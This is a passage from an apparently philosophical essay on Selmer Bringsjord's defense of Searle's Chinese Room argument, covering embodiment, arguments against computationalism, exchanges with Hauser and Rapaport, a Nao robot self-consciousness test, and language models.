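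The animat has a body and real neurons, so it would be a promising candidate for understanding if those were enough. Nasuto and Bishop argue that it still lacks a proper body, meaning one that regulates itself and has its own needs. They illustrate this with the man in the room, whose rulebook may let him discuss the outside world in Chinese but can't connect the Chinese question "Are you hungry?" with his own stomach. If the people outside kept him locked in, he would starve without being able to ask for food.

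They turn to rodents under remote control to show that even a complete living body is not enough. In 2002 John Chapin's group put electrodes in rats' brains, some in areas that process signals from the whiskers and one in a reward pathway. The rats learned to turn left or right on command and could be steered through a course, but refused to do things they perceived as dangerous. In a later experiment, Karl Deisseroth's group used light to activate neurons in the right motor cortex of a mouse. The mouse kept turning left while the light was on and went back to exploring when the light went off.

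Nasuto and Bishop then imagine extending this control until a mouse answers questions in Chinese by pressing levers. The mouse has a healthy brain and body, but they don't expect it to understand the questions, because its movements come from the experimenter's program and not from its own needs. Nasuto and colleagues compare the mouse to a patient with alien hand syndrome, who watches their arm move without willing it.

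The example is persuasive about the mouse, but the mouse isn't a philosophical zombie. It presumably feels and sees throughout, but it lacks control over its movements, as does the patient. Dennett could also reply that nobody else controls a robot running its own program. Nasuto and colleagues answer that a programmer has still imposed the program from outside, whereas a living thing sets constraints for itself. That difference may be important, but it is a theory about where meaning comes from, and the mouse experiments don't test it.

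Nasuto and colleagues claim only that *if* the Chinese Room argument holds, it also holds against robots and hybrids of machine and living tissue as engineers currently build them. They say explicitly that they are not trying to support the argument itself, and their claim gives doubters no new reason to accept it. They also differ from Bringsjord on what these systems lack. They ask future engineers to take the body seriously, which leaves open the possibility that an artificial system that must maintain its own life might one day understand.

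## How does the defense fit Bringsjord's wider case against computationalism?

The Chinese Room is one of Bringsjord's several arguments that persons are not computers. If it failed, he would still have a case, though a weaker one. He also rejects much of what Searle believed about minds and machines.

### Other arguments that persons are not computers

Bringsjord's 1992 book contains an argument from arbitrary realization. Computationalists hold that a mind depends on its program and not on the material that runs it. If they are right, anything that ran your program would feel what you feel. But almost anything can run a program, given enough parts and time. Rapaport (2022) recalls in *Will AI Succeed?* that Searle imagined a simulated brain built from beer cans, with levers to move them and windmills for power. If the beer cans would feel nothing, running the program isn't enough for feeling.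 The argument is only as strong as your confidence that the beer cans would feel nothing, which a convinced computationalist may not share.

Bringsjord and his Rensselaer colleague Michael Zenzen published an argument from irreversibility in 1997. It reappears in their book *Superminds* as *The Argument from Irreversibility* (2003). They argue that computation is reversible and cognition isn't, so cognition can't be computation.

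The premise that computation is reversible is true in one sense. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can do any computation reversibly if it keeps a record of its steps. But many computers keep no such record. One that adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5, for example, can't recover the 2 and the 3. A computationalist can say that the brain is a computer of this kind. To rule this out, Bringsjord and Zenzen need the stronger claim that no reversible process could amount to cognition, which is much harder to establish than the fact that our own thinking doesn't run backward.

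In *The zombie attack on the computational conception of mind*, Bringsjord (1999) argues from philosophical zombies, beings that carry out every computation that goes on in you but have no experience. He holds that such beings are possible, and if they are, your experience isn't just computation. Computationalists usually answer that we only seem able to imagine them, much as somebody who knew no chemistry might seem to imagine water without hydrogen.

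Bringsjord doesn't accept every argument for his conclusion. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and Penrose in 1989, inferred that minds are not machines, because we can see that the sentence is true but the machine can't prove it. Rapaport gives a standard reply, that we can see only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and a second computer could work that out about the first. Bringsjord has also attacked Penrose's argument in print, although he used Gödel's work in his own 1992 case.

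Bringsjord's arguments from arbitrary realization, irreversibility and zombies do not use the Chinese Room as a premise, so its failure would not refute them. It would weaken the arguments from arbitrary realization and zombies, though, because they rely, as the room does, on the judgment that all the right processing could occur without any experience. Someone who suspects that there is a second mind in Jonah's head will probably also suspect that there is one among the beer cans in the arbitrary realization argument. The irreversibility argument is the most independent of the three.

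### The exchange with Hauser

Hauser, who doubted that the man in the room could be sure he understood no Chinese, reviewed Bringsjord's 1992 book in *Minds and Machines* in 1997. In 2000 the journal printed Bringsjord's short reply, *Clarifying the Logic of Anti-Computationalism*, followed by Hauser's rejoinder, *Ordinary Devices*.

Hauser reviewed the book as a firm opponent of Searle. In *Searle's Chinese Box*, published the same year as the review, Hauser (1997) called the Chinese Room argument "logically and scientifically a dud" when used against the claim that computers can think or already do. He argued that it was a case of *ignoratio elenchi*, the fallacy of proving something other than the point at issue.

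Hauser thinks it takes little to be a thinker, as his earlier paper *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing* (1993) shows. He observes that his calculator calculates and that calculating is a kind of thinking, from which it seems to follow that the calculator thinks. Most people would deny this, but Hauser finds most ways of avoiding the conclusion unsatisfactory. Some standards that exclude the calculator would also exclude us, and others, such as self-consciousness, are ones we could never check in anybody else.

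Bringsjord can say that the calculator doesn't think, because it experiences nothing. Hauser can reply that this changes the subject, since people who say that a calculator calculates aren't talking about its experiences. Hauser is right that the Chinese Room doesn't refute every claim that computers think. But it still applies to anyone who says that a computer understands Chinese in the way a Chinese speaker does, including proponents of what Searle called strong AI.

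Whatever "thinking" means, Bringsjord needs to defend his assumption that engineers can build only automata. If he has shown that persons are not automata, it follows that nobody can build a person by building an automaton. But he predicts that the Person Building Project will fail altogether, which requires that assumption too. Searle would not have granted it, because he thought an artificial brain with the right chemistry might have a mind.

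### Persons as non-physical things

Searle held that brains are biological machines that cause minds. In a 2024 Mind Matters interview, *The Non-Physical Nature of Being*, Bringsjord says that he is "not a thoroughgoing Searlean" and that calling the mind biological amounts to calling it mysterious. Rapaport, from the opposite side of the debate, makes much the same complaint. Searle says that only something with the causal powers of a brain can understand, but Rapaport points out that this is circular, because Searle describes those powers only as the ones capable of producing perception, understanding and the like.

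Rapaport and Bringsjord draw opposite lessons from the gap. Rapaport suggests finding out what structure gives the brain its powers and then trying to reproduce it computationally. Bringsjord concludes that a person isn't a physical thing. He says we have hands and brains and can use them, "but they aren't us".

The interview is about a chapter Bringsjord wrote with Govindarajulu, and the argument begins with mathematics. Quicksort, a method for sorting a list, can be written on paper or shown running in an app, but Bringsjord says you understand it only when you grasp the concept behind all these versions. That concept isn't any one of its physical copies, so he concludes that it isn't physical. The interviewer, Pat Flynn, makes the same point with triangles. Any drawn triangle is slightly crooked and open to more than one interpretation, while the idea of a triangle is exact. The philosopher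 James Ross had argued from such cases that formal thinking is exact in a way that nothing physical can be, and therefore isn't physical.

Bringsjord knows that this doesn't yet tell us what *we* are. He mentions the philosopher Dale Jacquette, who agreed that thinking has non-physical properties but wouldn't say that thinkers are non-physical things. Bringsjord uses Searle to go further. If understanding quicksort were something physical, he reasons, it would have to consist of moving physical symbols very fast, and the Chinese Room shows that moving symbols isn't understanding. He concludes that the thing that understands isn't physical. He tells anyone who wants to resist this step that their "best bet is to knock down Searle".

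Searle himself would have resisted it in an easier way. The Chinese Room argument is about programs, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that *physical* processes can't produce understanding. A physical process may do more than carry out a program, and Searle thought that the chemistry of the brain did. Calling this mysterious is a fair criticism of his theory, but the mystery isn't evidence that brains don't produce understanding.

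Bringsjord supports the step with Leibniz's image of a visitor inside a thinking machine, which applies to brains as well as programs. Rapaport compares this reasoning to vitalism, the abandoned theory that life needs a special spirit, which people believed because they couldn't see how chemistry would produce life. He also quotes Dennett's account of how engineers get intelligence out of unintelligent parts. They divide the job of understanding a question among several systems, each less intelligent than the whole, and keep dividing until the smallest parts need only pick the larger of two numbers. A visitor who saw only those parts would miss how they are organized. Dennett's account works well for abilities such as answering questions, but it is less obvious that dividing a pain into small tasks would explain why it hurts, which is the kind of fact Bringsjord has in mind.

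### Dangerous machines without minds

Searle's claim that malice requires consciousness comes from his October 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy us. In a passage that appears in Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), Searle considers the obvious objection that if a computer can fly airplanes and drive cars, it doesn't matter whether it is conscious. He answers that the fear of a malicious machine is different, because it is a fear of real malice.

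Bringsjord replied in a 2015 article whose title begins *A Refutation of Searle on Bostrom*. His defense of the Chinese Room commits him to disagreeing with Searle here, because he believes that programs can produce ever more capable behavior without having minds, and behavior is what hurts people. If the slips leaving Searle's room went to an artillery unit, and one of them was an order in Chinese to shell a village, the shells would land even though the man who copied it out bore the village no malice and didn't know he had given an order.

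*Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* also says that Searle has things backward, and adds that many of the dangers don't involve malice. For example, a machine that ran the whole world economy could do enormous harm by deluding itself about what it was observing. David Chalmers, whom a reader quotes in the discussion of Forumite's question, thinks a computer with the right internal structure would have a mind, so he disagrees with Searle and Bringsjord about the Chinese Room. But he agrees with Bringsjord that systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

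In *What your computer still can't know*, Pietarinen defends Searle on this point against Bringsjord's refutation, claiming that a Turing machine can't compute information with consequences unless somebody observes its output. This may be a good objection to some theories of information, but it is a weak reason not to worry, because a computer that controls a weapon or a power station can have consequences before anybody looks at its output.

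Bringsjord objects to Searle's inference that an unconscious machine isn't dangerous because it can't literally be malicious. Searle may well be right that such a machine can't be malicious, and Bringsjord has no reason to dispute that.

### The robot that heard itself speak

If mindless machines can do harm, it makes sense to build mindless machines that behave well. Bringsjord and colleagues said this was the purpose of their 2015 robots. They argue that a morally competent agent must be able to think about itself, for example to work out that it is not to blame for something, so they tried to build a robot that could pass a test of self-consciousness.

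The test comes from Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information whose work Searle had attacked in the same 2014 review. Three robots each receive a pill. Some pills are harmless, and others make the robot unable to speak. The tester asks each robot which kind it received and accepts only an answer with a proof. At first no robot can know, but a robot that says so aloud learns that it can speak, and therefore that its pill was harmless.

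The team ran the test on three small humanoid Nao robots. After the team had secretly muted two of them, an experimenter tapped sensors on the robots' heads to stand in for giving them pills. When the tester asked which pill they had received, each robot tried to prove that it hadn't taken a "dumbing pill". Each failed and tried to say "I don't know", but only one made a sound. It heard itself, added this fact to its premises, and tried the proof again. A dumbing pill would have left it unable to speak, so it concluded that it hadn't taken one and said, "Sorry, I know now!"

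The reasoning uses a separate symbol for "I" because beliefs about oneself differ from beliefs about a named person. If you are Smith but have forgotten it, you can believe that you are late without believing that Smith is late. The team's logic preserves this difference, so the robot's conclusion is in the first person and not simply about a robot with a certain label.

The paper includes a disclaimer that Bringsjord doesn't believe any of these robots is self-conscious. He says true self-consciousness would require phenomenal consciousness, which no mere machine can have. Under the method he calls Psychometric AI, the question is whether engineers can build a robot that passes a well-defined test for a mental ability, rather than whether the robot has that ability. According to the disclaimer, some of his co-authors may reject his view, but this doesn't matter for the engineering.

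This is consistent, because a logician can write down the structure of self-knowledge, and a machine can follow it, even if no one has shown that being the machine feels like anything. But the demonstration doesn't support Bringsjord's view of consciousness either. A computationalist could watch the same robot and say that it has a small but genuine piece of self-knowledge.

The computer simulation that preceded the robots gives a reason to keep that piece very small. Instead of modeling hearing, the programmers gave the simulated robot the information that it had spoken, and a person then typed in the question again.

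### Rapaport's case that symbols can be enough

Rapaport wrote *Will AI Succeed?* as the "Yes" half of a planned debate book, and Bringsjord was to write the "No" half. They also disagree about what computing is. In a reply to Bringsjord, Rapaport accepts that one can study computation as a part of reasoning, but rejects Bringsjord's view that computation is a part of reasoning "and nothing more".

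In the debate book, Rapaport says that AI will have succeeded if it shows that all the essential aspects of cognition are computable. He says that only a mathematical or logical argument can prove that something isn't computable, and his model is Turing's proof about the halting problem. Turing supposed that one program could tell whether any given program would eventually stop on any given input, and derived a contradiction. Rapaport says that nobody has produced a comparable, generally accepted proof about cognition.

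This standard is too narrow to refute the Chinese Room argument. Searle grants that a program can produce perfect Chinese answers, but denies that computing them is enough for understanding them. Bringsjord expects machines to pass ever harder tests, so he could accept most of what Rapaport calls success and still write the "No" half of the book.

Rapaport answers Searle more directly with his theory that the right syntax can constitute semantics, which he discusses in *Semantics as Syntax* (2017). When somebody teaches you the word "kettle" by pointing at one, light from the kettle causes activity in your visual system, and the sound of the word causes activity in your auditory system. Your brain connects these two patterns of activity, and this entirely internal connection gives the word its meaning for you. A computer could make a similar connection between a word and a symbol that its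 camera produced.

Rapaport's theory is a better answer to Searle than just insisting that the system understands, because it describes something the man in the original room lacks. The man has the words but nothing that came from seeing the things they refer to. However, Searle's answer to the robot reply still applies to him. Rapaport therefore has to say that the system understands, so his theory works only if some form of the systems reply succeeds.

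He also answers the familiar remark that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. That is true of hurricanes, but a computer that simulates adding 2 and 3 really adds them, and one that simulates answering a question really answers it. If thinking is information processing, then simulated thinking is thinking. But Bringsjord denies that understanding is only information processing, and the addition example can't show that it is.

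Rapaport comes closer to Bringsjord on the subject of experience. He claims that nobody has a generally accepted argument against cognition being computable, and he names phenomenal consciousness as the one possible exception. But he adds that experience may belong to the physical material that carries out the thinking and not be essential to thinking. Bringsjord thinks understanding requires experience. The two could therefore agree about everything a machine does, and that it feels nothing, and still disagree about whether it understands.

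### What language models add

In the 2024 interview with Mind Matters, Bringsjord says that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 understand nothing, for the reason Searle gave, and that their mistakes confirm Searle's argument. In his view, these systems fail whenever a task calls for precise formal reasoning. He says that GPT-4 doesn't even have Euclid's definition of a triangle.

GPT-4's mistakes in formal reasoning are poor evidence for Searle's argument, because the man in his room makes none. If errors confirmed the argument, accurate answers would count against it, and later models are far better at formal reasoning than GPT-4 was. Flynn tells Bringsjord that he wouldn't rest the case on such failures. He says that if a machine did understand, he would apply the same arguments to it and conclude that it had a non-physical side too.

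In his 2026 paper, Rapaport also denies that current language models are intelligent in the full sense, because he thinks they don't form their own intentions, don't care whether what they say is true, and have no organized model of the world to reason from. He presents these missing abilities as research goals and warns that models may already have met some of them. Parts of his list are indeed already out of date, since AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks.

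One goal on Rapaport's list is for a system to take account of its own output, which he says needn't involve consciousness. The Nao robot did this in one very small situation, when it heard itself say "I don't know". Rapaport could count that as a modest step toward intelligence, but Bringsjord sees it as no step toward understanding. He would say the same of a language model that met every goal on the list.

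Both men expect the public to be less strict. Rapaport worries that people already trust chatbots because they talk well, and he wants users to judge them more skeptically. Bringsjord predicts that many people will come to believe a new kind of being has arrived, and that some "may even worship it". He says he is working on whether machines can convince us that they understand advanced mathematics, although he is sure they won't.
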